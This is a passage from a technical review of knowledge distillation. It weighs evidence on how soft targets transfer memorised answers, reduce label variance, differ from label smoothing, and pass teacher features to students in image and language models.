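The speech experiment tested whether soft targets can make up for missing data. The teacher and student networks had the same architecture, a version of the one in Android voice search, with 85 million parameters. Both assigned one of 14,000 labels to each frame, a short slice of audio. The teacher had trained on all of the roughly 700 million examples.

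| Targets | Share of data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 100% | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| Labels | 3% | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| Soft targets | 3% | 65.4% | 57.0% |

Soft targets recovered 87% of the accuracy lost by using less data. When Hinton and colleagues trained a network on labels, they had to stop early because its test accuracy fell sharply after reaching 44.5%. They didn't need to stop early with the student, which was trained on soft targets.

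In another speech experiment, a network distilled from an ensemble of ten labelled 60.8% of frames correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ensemble and 58.9% for a single network trained on labels.

The result with 3% of the data has two possible explanations. The soft targets may have carried information about the other 97%, or they may only have stopped the student from overfitting. Speech is full of regularities, and 3% of this data was still about 20 million examples, so a student could learn a lot from those examples alone if it didn't overfit.

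### Memorised data as a cleaner test

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, separated these explanations by training a teacher on random inputs, each assigned a random class, which it could fit only by memorising them. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft targets for some of these inputs and tested it on the rest, which the teacher had also memorised.

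A student trained on images can classify a new picture correctly by learning a pattern from its own examples, and anything that reduces overfitting will help. When the labels are random, however, the student's examples contain no information about the held-out ones, so a student trained on labels can only guess, and smoothing the labels would not help. If a student trained on soft targets does better than chance, the targets must have carried information about answers it never saw.

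In a small example with three classes, a student trained on labels for 60% of the data got about 30% of the held-out answers right, while one trained on soft targets got about 50%. With 20 classes and a larger network, the student trained on labels got 6% right and the one trained on soft targets got 66%.

The simplest case, a linear teacher with two classes, shows how this can happen. The teacher computes one logit, z = w · x, where x is a list of d input numbers and w is a list of d weights. The sign of z gives the class. Each logit the student receives is a linear equation in the d unknown weights, so d independent equations are enough to solve for all of them. The student then matches the teacher on every possible input. If the teacher memorised n examples and the student receives the logits for a fraction ρ of them, this happens once

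ρn ≥ d

A linear teacher with d weights can memorise up to about 2d random examples, so both conditions can hold. Behrens and Zdeborová used d = 1,600. Suppose such a teacher memorises 2,400 examples and the student receives logits for 1,920 of them. The student can work out all 1,600 weights and use them to find the other 480 answers. Hard labels for the same 1,920 examples would reveal only the sign of each logit, and many sets of weights fit those signs.

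The soft targets of a network with a hidden layer can also leak everything it has memorised. In one experiment, the teacher memorised 100,000 examples in 100 classes, and the student received soft targets for 65% of them. Partway through training, the student's accuracy jumped to 100% on both these examples and the rest. Behrens and Zdeborová interpret this as a switch from memorising the soft targets to reproducing the teacher's function.

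They also tested GPT-2, an early language model, on 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned one of 1,000 classes. Students that received soft targets for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences got 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the held-out classes right, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Teacher and student both started from the pretrained GPT-2. In *Subliminal Learning*, a shared starting point also lets traits pass from teacher to student through unrelated data.

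Behrens and Zdeborová ran their own version of the missing-digit test. Removing one of 100 classes from the transfer set left the student's accuracy on that class high. Accuracy fell badly when they instead kept the class but set its probability to zero in the soft targets of all the others. The other classes' targets evidently held much of the information about it, but the zeros may exaggerate the effect because they are also false values for the student to copy.

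### When the leakage fails

Leakage depends strongly on temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, soft targets turn into hard labels and leakage stops. Behrens and Zdeborová showed how this affects a student by using addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained a small transformer on 30% of all possible sums and stopped training after it had memorised them but before it had learned to add.

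At a temperature of 10, students with enough soft targets correctly answered all the sums that the teacher had memorised but they hadn't trained on. They also acquired the teacher's failure to generalise. On sums that the teacher had never seen, they did about as badly as the teacher, even after training for five times as long. At a temperature of 0.1, the choice of teacher made no difference, and students with enough data eventually learned to add.

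Leakage also fails when the student receives too few soft targets, or when the teacher has more examples than it can memorise. In the second case, the student may still copy the teacher exactly, including its wrong answers. Setting even the smallest of a target's 100 probabilities to zero also did serious damage where the student would otherwise have recovered the teacher's whole function. Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that the common practice of keeping only the few largest probabilities would prevent this kind of transfer.

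They used synthetic data and mostly small networks, though *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* (Behrens, 2025) also found leakage with randomised real-world data. Leakage seems to be smaller on ordinary tasks. *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* (Luo et al., 2026) studied teachers that had trained on test data and found that distillation removed most of their unfair advantage, with rare exceptions. More of the advantage remained when Luo et al. made the training and test data less alike. This fits the random-label results, where the held-out answers have nothing in common with the student's own examples.

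Even a small leak of information can matter for privacy. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues built attacks that infer whether a particular example was in a network's training data, and found that distillation gave the teacher's data only limited protection.

### How outputs on some inputs constrain the rest

If "where" refers to the function a network computes, a teacher's competence is its whole mapping from inputs to outputs. The results with missing digits and memorised data show that the answers in this mapping are not independent of one another. Matching the teacher closely enough on the other nine digits constrains how a student answers on 3s.

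In the linear example, 1,600 logits determine the teacher's function only because the student is also linear. Countless non-linear functions would match the same logits but give different answers on other inputs, and the student's architecture rules them out. So even if competence belongs to the function, recovering that function from a sample of outputs also depends on which functions the student can represent and which of them its training tends to produce.

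A student can learn from images that don't resemble those in its task. Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, trained students only on images of random noise, labelled with a teacher's soft targets. The students reached 82% accuracy on MNIST, or 93% when the noise images were chosen so that the teacher assigned about equally many to each digit. The same two methods gave only 14% and 31% on CIFAR-10, where the teacher's accuracy was 83%. Rotating, flipping and otherwise varying the balanced noise images raised the students' CIFAR-10 accuracy from 31% to 67%.

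Real images can constrain a student less than noise does if they cover too little of the teacher's function. When Nayak and colleagues trained a student on real photographs from only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, it reached 19.6% accuracy, about what it would score by recognising only those two classes.

Training on a transfer set can also affect a student's answers on kinds of image that the set does not contain. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) found that students agreed with their teachers more often than independently trained networks did on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches and silhouettes, whether or not the teachers were right. Earlier work had found little such difference on familiar images, perhaps because independently trained networks already agree on most of them.

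## Whether the teacher only supplies better labels

Experiments with memorised data show that soft targets can carry answers the student never saw. But on the ordinary tasks most students learn, the teacher may help for a simpler reason, by replacing poor labels with better ones. If that were the whole explanation, careful human annotators could do the teacher's job.

"Better labels" can mean at least five different changes to the labels. The table shows each one applied to a photograph labeled dog, in a task with four classes (dog, cat, cow and car).

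| Change | Effect on the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting wrong labels | The right class replaces a wrong one | The animal is really a cat, so cat gets 1 |
| Simplifying hard regions | Similar inputs with conflicting labels all get the same label | Most photographs like this one show cats, so cat gets 1 even if this animal is a dog |
| Weighting by the teacher's confidence | The hard label stays, but the example counts for less if the teacher is unsure | Dog gets 1, and the loss is multiplied by 0.7 |
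| Uniform smoothing | All classes share a little of the probability equally | 0.925 for dog, 0.025 for each other class |
| Estimating the true class probabilities | The target becomes the frequency of each class among inputs like this one | 0.7 dog, 0.25 cat, 0.04 cow, 0.01 car |

### The variance of a hard label

Estimation has the most developed theory. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) starts from the loss that training is meant to reduce, averaged over every input the network might receive. If p*ᵢ(x) is the true probability that input x belongs to class i, then x should contribute −Σᵢ p*ᵢ(x) log qᵢ(x) to that loss. Training on hard labels instead uses −log q_y(x), where y is a single class drawn at random according to those probabilities.

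Suppose 70% of photographs of a certain blurry kind show dogs and 30% show cats. The hard target for dog is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.7 and has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The exact soft target is always 0.7, so its variance is zero. A student that predicts 0.7 for dog has a loss of 0.36 when the label is dog and 1.20 when it is cat, for an average of 0.61. With the exact soft target, its loss is 0.61 on every such photograph.

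Menon and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed student, the training loss varies no more from sample to sample with the true probabilities than with hard labels. The variation is equal only if the labels are certain, or if the student's loss would be the same for every possible label. Some variation always remains because the inputs are also sampled at random.

A teacher can estimate the 0.7 even though each of its training photographs had only one label. Networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the output for one blurry photograph reflects the labels of many similar ones. The estimate will rarely be exact, but it doesn't have to be. The next table compares several targets for "dog" by their average squared distance from 0.7.

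| Target for dog | Average | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Smoothed label (5% moved to the other class) | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Overconfident teacher, always 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.084 |
| Underconfident teacher, always 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Exact soft target | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Smoothing accepts a small bias (the average is slightly wrong) in return for lower variance. The two teachers accept more bias and have no variance at all. Menon and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound:

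E[(L̃ − L)²] ≤ V/N + c · (E‖p(x) − p*(x)‖)²

L̃ is the student's loss on N examples with the teacher's targets, and L is the student's true expected loss. V is the variance of the soft loss on a single input, p(x) is the teacher's probabilities for input x, and c is a constant. Increasing N shrinks the first term but not the second, which depends only on the teacher's errors.

The blurry photographs behave the same way. The average of 21 hard labels has a squared error of 0.01, the same as the underconfident teacher's, and more labels reduce it further. The average of just three labels has a lower error than the overconfident teacher. Distillation should therefore help most when data is scarce, and an imperfect teacher should eventually limit the student. Busbridge and colleagues saw this in language models, where training on labels overtook distillation when there was enough text.

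The bound also implies that a teacher's accuracy matters less than the quality of its probabilities. On an artificial problem with known probabilities, Menon and colleagues built equally accurate teachers that distorted the probabilities by different amounts. The undistorted teacher produced the most accurate student. On CIFAR-100, they distilled ResNets with 8 to 56 layers into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their loss on test images rose, which means their probabilities got worse. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

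This could explain some cases of the capacity gap, but not the one that Busbridge and colleagues found in language models. That gap depended on the teacher's loss, which already measures how good the teacher's probabilities are.

The theory also assumes that the teacher and the student train on separate samples, which is often false, and it explains loss better than accuracy. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) notes that the lower variance follows from a standard law of probability, but objects that this does not explain why the student should classify more inputs correctly.

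### Born-again networks

A born-again network is a student with the same architecture as its teacher. Furlanello and colleagues trained their students on the same images as the teachers, so the assumption of separate samples does not hold. Even so, all four students discussed earlier were more accurate than their teachers on CIFAR-100.

Correcting labels can't explain much of this improvement. Furlanello and colleagues note that their teachers generally reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training images, so the teacher's top class was almost always the original label, even when that label was wrong. Simplification can't explain much of it either, because it also works by changing the top class.

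Weighting is a better candidate. With a soft target, the gradient on the correct class's logit is q_c − p_c instead of q_c − 1, where q_c is the student's probability for that class and p_c is the teacher's, so the student gets a weaker push on examples where the teacher is unsure. When Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the wrong-class probabilities in the soft targets, students kept 38% of the gain, and weighting might have been the reason. To test weighting alone, they trained students on hard labels and multiplied each example's loss by the teacher's highest probability, rescaled within each batch.

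| Parameters | Labels | Weighted labels | Intact soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 18.25% | 17.84% | 16.95% |
| 16 million | 17.69% | 17.42% | 16.69% |
| 22 million | 17.16% | 17.16% | 16.36% |
| 50 million | 16.87% | 17.12% | 16.00% |

Furlanello and colleagues write that weighting helped three of the four models, but by these test errors two improved, one stayed the same and one got worse. On average, weighting gained about a tenth as much as intact soft targets did. The experiment may understate the value of weighting, because teachers that classify every training image correctly are probably confident about most of them, which would make the weights nearly equal.

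Adding the original labels to the soft targets made all four students worse, by between 0.14 and 0.73 points. The variance account predicts this, because hard labels put the noise back. For two language models, however, distillation worked only when the loss also included the true next word, perhaps because those teachers were far from fitting their training text.

### Inaccurate teachers and uniform smoothing

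Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, argued that softness matters at least as much as the similarities between classes. At a temperature of 1, the usual distillation loss is the same as training on a mixed target:

(1 − α) · y + α · p

Label smoothing replaces the teacher's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which gives each of the N classes probability 1/N. Yuan and colleagues therefore describe distillation as smoothing with a learned distribution. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show whether the teacher only supplies better labels, because any soft target fits this description, however much information it contains.

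Their experiments are harder to dismiss. They stopped training some teachers early and used them to teach MobileNetV2, a small image classifier that reached 68.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when trained on labels.

| Teacher | Accuracy when stopped early | Student's gain | Accuracy when fully trained | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.5% | 2.27 | 75.9% | 2.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 45.8% | 3.09 | 78.2% | 2.66 |
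| ResNeXt-29 | 51.9% | 3.14 | 81.0% | 3.27 |

A ResNet-18 teacher that had seen the training set only once provided 85% of the gain that a fully trained ResNet-18 did. Teaching also worked in reverse. When MobileNetV2 was the teacher, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.3%.

A teacher with low accuracy may still pass on reliable similarities between classes, contrary to what Yuan and colleagues infer, because accuracy depends only on the top class. A network that constantly mistakes maples for oaks has low accuracy but has learned that they look alike. The poor teacher's 15.5% accuracy is also far above the 1% expected from guessing. Controls with uniform or random soft targets are more informative.

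The half-trained ResNet-50 was a better teacher than the fully trained one. This gives some support to the simplification account, because a network that has not yet fitted the unusual examples may provide targets that are easier to learn. But the half-trained network may also be less overconfident, in which case the variance account explains the result equally well.

Yuan and colleagues also point out that soft targets approach the uniform distribution as the temperature rises. But distillation at high temperature amounts to matching logits, so the information about classes remains even when the probabilities are almost equal.

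*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) compared label smoothing with distillation on CIFAR-10 across a range of temperatures, using a common measure of how much probability the targets put on wrong classes. Every student distilled from a teacher trained on hard labels beat the students trained with label smoothing. The teacher's training accuracy was almost perfect, so the distilled students' advantage did not come from corrected labels.

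Müller and colleagues also found that smoothing could make a network a worse teacher. In a version of Hinton's experiment with handwritten digits, replacing the teacher's dropout with smoothing cut the teacher's test errors from 67 to 59 but raised the student's from 74 to 91. They explain that smoothing makes the teacher treat all training examples of a class almost identically, which erases information about how much a particular 2 looks like a 3.

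But 91 errors is far fewer than the 146 that Hinton and colleagues reported for a small network trained on labels alone. If that figure is a fair baseline for the repeat, most of the gain remained even though much of this information was lost. Soft targets may have helped here mainly by limiting overfitting.

Later results complicate the claim that label smoothing makes a network a worse teacher. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports that students of teachers trained with smoothing did about as well as other students, or better. In *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022), Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to temperature and recommended a low temperature for teachers trained with smoothing.

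### When the student has less data

Despite these disputes, a 2025 survey by Mansourian and colleagues still likens distillation on logits to smoothing. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) tested this comparison by varying how much data the student received. The teacher and student were both ResNet-18s. The smoothing settings came from Yuan and colleagues and may not have been ideal for this network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the gains in percentage points.

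| Share of data | Labels | Gain from smoothing | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | 0.4 | 25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | 0.5 | 16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | 0.6 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that distillation is not a form of label smoothing, but their comparison is confounded because the teacher had trained on all the data. At 10%, the distilled student could learn indirectly from the other 90%, as in the speech experiment with 3% of the data, while the smoothed student could not. The 25.5-point difference therefore shows that a teacher trained on all the data helps much more than uniform smoothing. Measuring how much a teacher adds when it has seen only the student's data would take a teacher trained on the same 10%.

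The bottom row avoids this problem because the student trained on all the data, so the teacher had no extra examples. Distillation still gained about four times as much as smoothing. On CIFAR-10, distillation gained 1.5 points and smoothing gained 0.3. Lanzillotta and colleagues call the gains at full data similar, but these results are the fairest evidence in their paper against smoothing as the explanation. Even so, distillation adds only a couple of points when the teacher has no advantage in data.

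Replacing the teacher's soft outputs with hard labels reduced the gain, especially when the student had little data. A hard label from the teacher can correct or simplify the original label but can't express uncertainty, so correction and simplification alone were not enough to produce the full gain.

Another of their experiments fits the trade-off between bias and variance well, since a flawed teacher should help a student when labels are few and harm it when they are plentiful. They took teachers trained on a large photograph collection, retrained only the final layer for a new task, and distilled them into new students. On 8,144 photographs of cars, a teacher with 55.0% accuracy raised its student's accuracy from 70.2% to 73.8%. On 75,750 photographs of food, a teacher with 70.8% accuracy lowered its student's accuracy from 81.8% to 75.1%. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the number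 of labels may not fully explain the contrast.

### Weak teachers of language models

Language models are a useful test of relabelling because the next word is often uncertain. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, a study from May 2026, most students had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. They learned from a mixture of the true next token and the teacher's probabilities, in proportions chosen separately for each teacher and type of test.

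A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, was smaller than the student and trained on fewer tokens, but it still improved the student's average score on 15 benchmarks by a relative 1.3%, or about half a percentage point. Part of that gain could be chance, because it comes from the best of six mixtures. The student also became 1.2% worse at predicting new text of the kind it had trained on, measured by perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy). The weakest teachers, trained on 10 billion tokens with 0.7 or 1.7 billion parameters, made the student worse on all three types of test.

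A teacher of the student's own size, trained on the same amount of text, gave more consistent results. It improved the student's perplexity by 1.0% on familiar kinds of text and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones, and benchmark scores by 1.5%. The paper compares this to born-again networks, but the teacher and student were trained on different samples from the same pool of text. The teacher had probably trained on passages that the student hadn't, so this result may have the same confound as Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiment.

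Weak teachers helped only when the true next token made up most of the student's training target. When the target consisted only of the teacher's probabilities, the small teacher trained on 30 billion tokens worsened the student's perplexity by 32%.

To find which tokens benefit, the paper then sorts them by the entropy of a label-trained model's predictions, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. At the best mixture for each teacher, perplexity improved by at most about 1% on the lowest-entropy tokens and by 4% to 12% on the highest-entropy tokens.

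Smoothing should have the opposite pattern. It pulls every prediction towards the uniform distribution, and the distance of a prediction from uniform is

log V − H

where V is the number of possible tokens and H is the entropy of the prediction. A confident prediction is a long way from uniform, so smoothing changes it a lot and can correct overconfidence. A prediction on a hard token is already spread out, which leaves smoothing little to do. A teacher, by contrast, can show which of the many candidates are more likely.

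The paper says that this "definitively refutes" the idea that distillation is merely regularisation like label smoothing. That claim is too strong, because the smoothing pattern was calculated, not measured on a model trained with smoothing. A large change to a prediction is also not necessarily an improvement. Müller and colleagues found that smoothing a translation model improved its translations but worsened its log-likelihood, from which perplexity is computed.

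Even if the calculation is right, it is evidence only against uniform smoothing. Better estimates of the true probabilities should also help most on tokens that are hard to predict, because hard labels are noisiest there. The total variance of a hard label over all classes is 1 − Σᵢ (p*ᵢ)², where p*ᵢ is the true probability of token i. This is about 0.02 when one token has a 99% chance of coming next, and 0.9 when ten tokens are equally likely. The variance account would therefore predict the measured pattern.

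The effect of distillation depended on which models ranked the true token among their ten most likely. For about 68% of tokens, both the teacher and the label-trained model did, and distillation changed almost nothing. When only the teacher did, which was the case for 2% to 5% of tokens, the student's perplexity improved by 30% to 40%. When only the label-trained model did, the student's perplexity worsened by 55% to 65%. Part of this contrast would appear with any second model, because the groups were defined partly by where the label-trained model had failed or succeeded. For the remaining 23% of tokens, where neither model did, perplexity still improved by about 10%, so lower-ranked probabilities may help too.

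### When relabelling and dark knowledge coincide

Weighting by confidence uses only p_c, the probability of the correct class, and ignores how the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes. Uniform smoothing splits it equally and uses the same p_c for every example. Each can help a student a little, but neither accounts for most of the gain in experiments that isolate its effect. Correcting labels may matter more when many labels are wrong and the teacher has not learned to reproduce the mistakes. The evidence for simplification is only indirect.

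The part of the relabelling explanation that holds up best is that the teacher estimates the true class probabilities. Estimating them requires both p_c and the shares, which are the dark knowledge. If the shares are close to the true ones, "the teacher supplies better labels" and "the student learns from dark knowledge" describe the same thing. In that case, an experiment showing that the shares are useful can't favour one explanation over the other. Menon and colleagues also connect the two explanations, treating a teacher's scores for wrong classes as information about the true class probabilities.

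In some cases, only one of the two explanations can apply. With two classes, the single wrong class always receives all of the probability assigned to wrong classes, so there is no dark knowledge in this sense. A teacher can still remove the variance of the labels, as with the blurry dogs and cats.

In Behrens and Zdeborová's memorised data, by contrast, the classes were random, so the teacher's small probabilities for wrong classes could not reflect any real resemblance between classes. They still helped the student recover answers it had not seen. These probabilities were statistically poor labels, but they were useful to the student because they carried information about the function the teacher computes.

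## Whether the student learns the teacher's features

Dark knowledge and relabelling describe what the targets contain, but not what happens inside a student that learns to match them. The student may be acquiring the teacher's features.

A feature might be the presence of a wheel, but researchers have not agreed on an exact definition, as Jiang, Baek and Kolter acknowledge in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023). Each experiment therefore measures some stand-in for features, and its result depends partly on which stand-in the researchers choose.

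A student can learn useful features without learning the teacher's features, since soft targets might help it find features that any good network would find. We can conclude that its features came from a particular teacher only if it resembles that teacher more than a student trained on labels does, and more than a student distilled in the same way from a different teacher does.

### Several ways to recognise a car

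Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, worked out how a student could learn a teacher's features from its outputs alone. Their multi-view theory starts from the fact that the object in most pictures can be recognised in several ways. A car may be recognisable from its wheels, windows or headlights alone, but a photograph taken from the front may not show the wheels.

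Suppose there are two classes, cars and cats, with two features each: wheels and headlights for cars, ears and eyes for cats. In 80% of pictures both features of the class appear at full strength, which counts as a weight of 1. Another 10% show only the first feature and 10% only the second. Every picture also has a faint trace, with a weight of 0.1, of one feature from the other class, as when headlights look a little like a cat's eyes. Training then goes as follows:

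1. A network trained on hard labels quickly picks up one feature for each class. Which one depends on its random starting weights.
2. Those features are enough to classify 90% of the training pictures. Once the network classifies a picture confidently, that picture contributes almost nothing to the gradient.
3. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the missing features, so it memorises them. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training pictures and about 90% on new ones.
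4. Networks with other starting weights pick up other features. If each choice is a coin toss, the chance that ten networks all miss the same feature of a given class is only 1 in 512. Their average therefore almost certainly draws on every feature.
5. A student trained to match that average has to learn the features that a label-trained network would miss.

The last step depends on the small scores for wrong classes. Suppose a network's score for a class is the total weight of the features it has learned for that class. The table shows the scores for a picture that shows a car's wheels and headlights, along with a trace of a cat's eyes.

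| Network | Features learned | Car score | Cat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wheels, ears | 1 | 0 |
| B | Headlights, eyes | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average of A and B | All four | 1 | 0.05 |

Training on the hard label wouldn't change network A, because A already classifies the picture correctly. The averaged target includes a small positive score for cat, which A can match by learning to detect the trace of eyes. A would then also recognise cats whose ears are hidden, even though it learned to detect eyes from a picture of a car. Something similar may have happened when Hinton's student learned to recognise 3s from pictures of other digits.

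### What the theorems assume

Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this argument for a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent. They assume a large number of classes, k, and divide each input into k² patches, most of which contain only noise and weak traces of features. Each class has two features, all features are orthogonal, and every label is correct. A fraction μ of the inputs are single-view, meaning one of the class's two features is weak or missing.

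| Network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Single network trained on labels | Between 0.49μ and 0.51μ |
| Ensemble | At most 0.01μ |
| Student of the ensemble | At most 0.01μ |
| Student of another single network | At most 0.26μ |

All four classify every training example correctly. The single network lacks one feature in nearly every class, so it fails on about half of the single-view inputs. In the last row, the student first trains on labels and then learns to match a second network with the same architecture. Before this matching, the two networks have learned the same feature in about half of the classes, so together they miss half as many features as either does alone. This result also requires a class's two features to be about equally strong.

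The last row gives an inexact explanation of born-again networks, since Furlanello and colleagues' students learned from their teachers from the start. The theorems prove that, under these conditions, a student can learn its teacher's features from the teacher's outputs. Experiments have to test whether this happens in deep networks trained on photographs.

### Tests on real networks

Allen-Zhu and Li trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-100, distilled each ensemble into single networks of the same architecture, and then averaged ten of those students.

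| Architecture | Single network | Ensemble | Student | Ensemble of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 73.57% | 75.60% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 78.94% | 80.35% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 83.75% | 84.87% |

Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten ResNet-34s jointly as one large network, which reached only 68.88%, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from its size.

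They conclude from the last column that each student had already learned most of the ensemble's features, so averaging several students added little. But it still added 1.1 to 2.0 points, 30% to 39% of what averaging added for the label-trained networks. Averaging could also add little because students that copy the same targets would tend to agree, whatever features they used.

A comparison with models that cannot learn features is more informative. These were linear models on fixed random features, so training could change only how they combined those features. Averaging ten of them raised accuracy, but distilling the average mostly failed. Of nine such models on CIFAR-10, seven produced students that were less accurate than the best single model, and no student recovered more than 16% of the ensemble's gain, compared with 37% to 70% for the students in the table. If soft targets helped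 only because they are less noisy than labels, one would expect them to help the linear models too.

Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for multiple views in the data. They trained new networks on the output of an intermediate layer of an existing network, giving each new network only an eighth of that layer's channels. In one case, with this restriction, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.12% to 69.21%, but the accuracy of an ensemble fell only from 79.63% to 78.20%. The layer evidently held several partly separate sets of evidence about the same pictures, and the ensemble combined them by averaging.

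### Repeated distillation

If a student adds its own features to its teacher's, as the multi-view theory holds, then using that student as the next teacher should add still more. Pham, Cho and colleagues tried this for three rounds with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022). Accuracy rose from 95.57% to 95.80% in the first round, then was 95.58% in the second and 95.62% in the third. They take this as evidence that the theory is not a sufficient explanation.

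The test is not very sensitive, though. If the theory is right, each round halves the error caused by missing features, so each gain should be about half the previous one. The first gain was 0.23 points, so the second should be about 0.12, which is about how much accuracy varied between repeated runs. The fall in the second round still counts against the theory. But when Pham and colleagues used stronger data augmentation with the same loss weights, accuracy rose in every round, from 97.15% to 97.24%, 97.39% and 97.44%.

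Their alternative explanation is that distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Their results on photographs of house numbers don't fit this well. The first student there was more accurate than its teacher, at 95.94% against 95.23%, but its minimum was sharper on both of their measures. A student could also reach a flatter minimum while learning new features, because flatness describes the loss near a network's weights, not what the network detects.

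### Copying a hidden layer

A more direct way to transfer features is to make the student match the teacher's internal activity. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, trained a student's middle layer to predict the teacher's middle layer, using the loss

½ ‖h_T(x) − r(h_S(x))‖²

where h_T(x) and h_S(x) are the two layers' activity on input x, and r is a small learned layer that converts the student's activity to the teacher's size. They then trained the whole student with ordinary distillation. On handwritten digits, a student with about 30,000 parameters had an error of 1.9% when trained on labels, 0.65% with distillation alone, and 0.51% with the extra matching.

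The student's units don't need to correspond one to one with the teacher's, because r can recombine the student's activity. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) checks for such a correspondence in a toy setting, where one layer learns to reproduce the output of another whose neurons are known. A student of the same width recovered many of the teacher's neurons. It matched their effects on the output more closely than the inputs they responded to. Narrower students recovered fewer neurons and matched them less closely. Ordinary distillation could well recover less, because class probabilities constrain a student much less than a layer's full output does.

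### Counting features in students and teachers

In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim looked for shared features after ordinary distillation. They compared 20 label-trained ResNet-18s, 20 ResNet-18 students and 20 ResNet-152 teachers, all trained on CIFAR-100. They counted features by a method that Jiang and colleagues had developed:

1. Record each network's activity on a set of images, in the last layer before the outputs.
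2. Find the 50 principal components of that activity, the directions along which it varies most. Each component is a candidate feature.
3. Measure how strongly components from different networks correlate across the images, ignoring the sign. Components with a correlation above a threshold go into the same cluster, which counts as one feature.
4. Count a feature as present in an image if a component in its cluster exceeds a second threshold.

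The students shared 170 clusters with their 152-layer teachers and 132 with label-trained networks of their own architecture. The label-trained networks and the teachers shared 96. Kang and Kim also report that the label-trained networks used an average of 71 features per image, compared with 60 for the students and 59 for the teachers. They conclude that distillation teaches a student to classify each image with fewer, more widely useful features.

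The averages per image don't support that conclusion. They are pooled totals that count a feature if any of the 20 networks of that kind has it. No single network can use 60 or 71 features on an image, because each supplies only 50 components. Twenty similar networks produce fewer distinct features in total than twenty varied ones, even if each network uses just as many. The drop from 71 to 60 may therefore mean only that the students were more alike, which would fit the smaller gain that Allen-Zhu and Li got from averaging students.

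The larger overlap with teachers is better evidence, but the method could produce some of it too. The logits are a linear function of the last layer's activity. Distillation trains the student's logits to match the teacher's, so the directions that determine them will tend to correlate. In Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, 50 components preserved all of the accuracy, so those components held nearly everything that the final step used. The overlap may therefore partly reflect the matching outputs.

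Accuracy is another possible cause. Jiang and colleagues found that networks with 84.5% accuracy had more similar leading components than networks with 67.9%, although none had a teacher. A student that becomes more accurate for any reason may therefore come to resemble an accurate teacher. Kang and Kim's experiment can't rule this out because it included no students of other teachers and no networks trained on labels to matching accuracy. The same problem affects *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that distilled language models share more of their teachers' important interactions between parts of the input than undistilled ones do. It also affects Lanzillotta and colleagues' finding that students' layers resemble their teachers' more when data is scarce.

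Jiang and colleagues used the same counting method to challenge the multi-view theory. On CIFAR-10, ensembles were more confident about images with fewer features, whereas the theory treats images with all of their class's features as easy. On CIFAR-100, however, Kang and Kim found that confident predictions went with more features, so the objection may hold only for some datasets. It also assumes that principal components are the kind of feature the theory describes, but Jiang and colleagues found that individual components had no obvious visual meaning and appeared across many classes.

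### Class similarity without a teacher

Kang and Kim also asked how much of a teacher's dark knowledge a network could discover on its own. For each class, they averaged the teacher's probabilities over the test images and compared them with how often a label-trained network mistook that class for each of the others. The correlation was about 0.85 when they left out the correct class.

This suggests that much of the similarity between classes lies in the data. The overlap of 0.38 mentioned earlier shows that the match is looser than the correlation implies. With 100 classes there are 9,900 pairs, and a few commonly confused ones can dominate a correlation. The comparison also uses class averages, so it leaves out any information about individual images in the teacher's targets.

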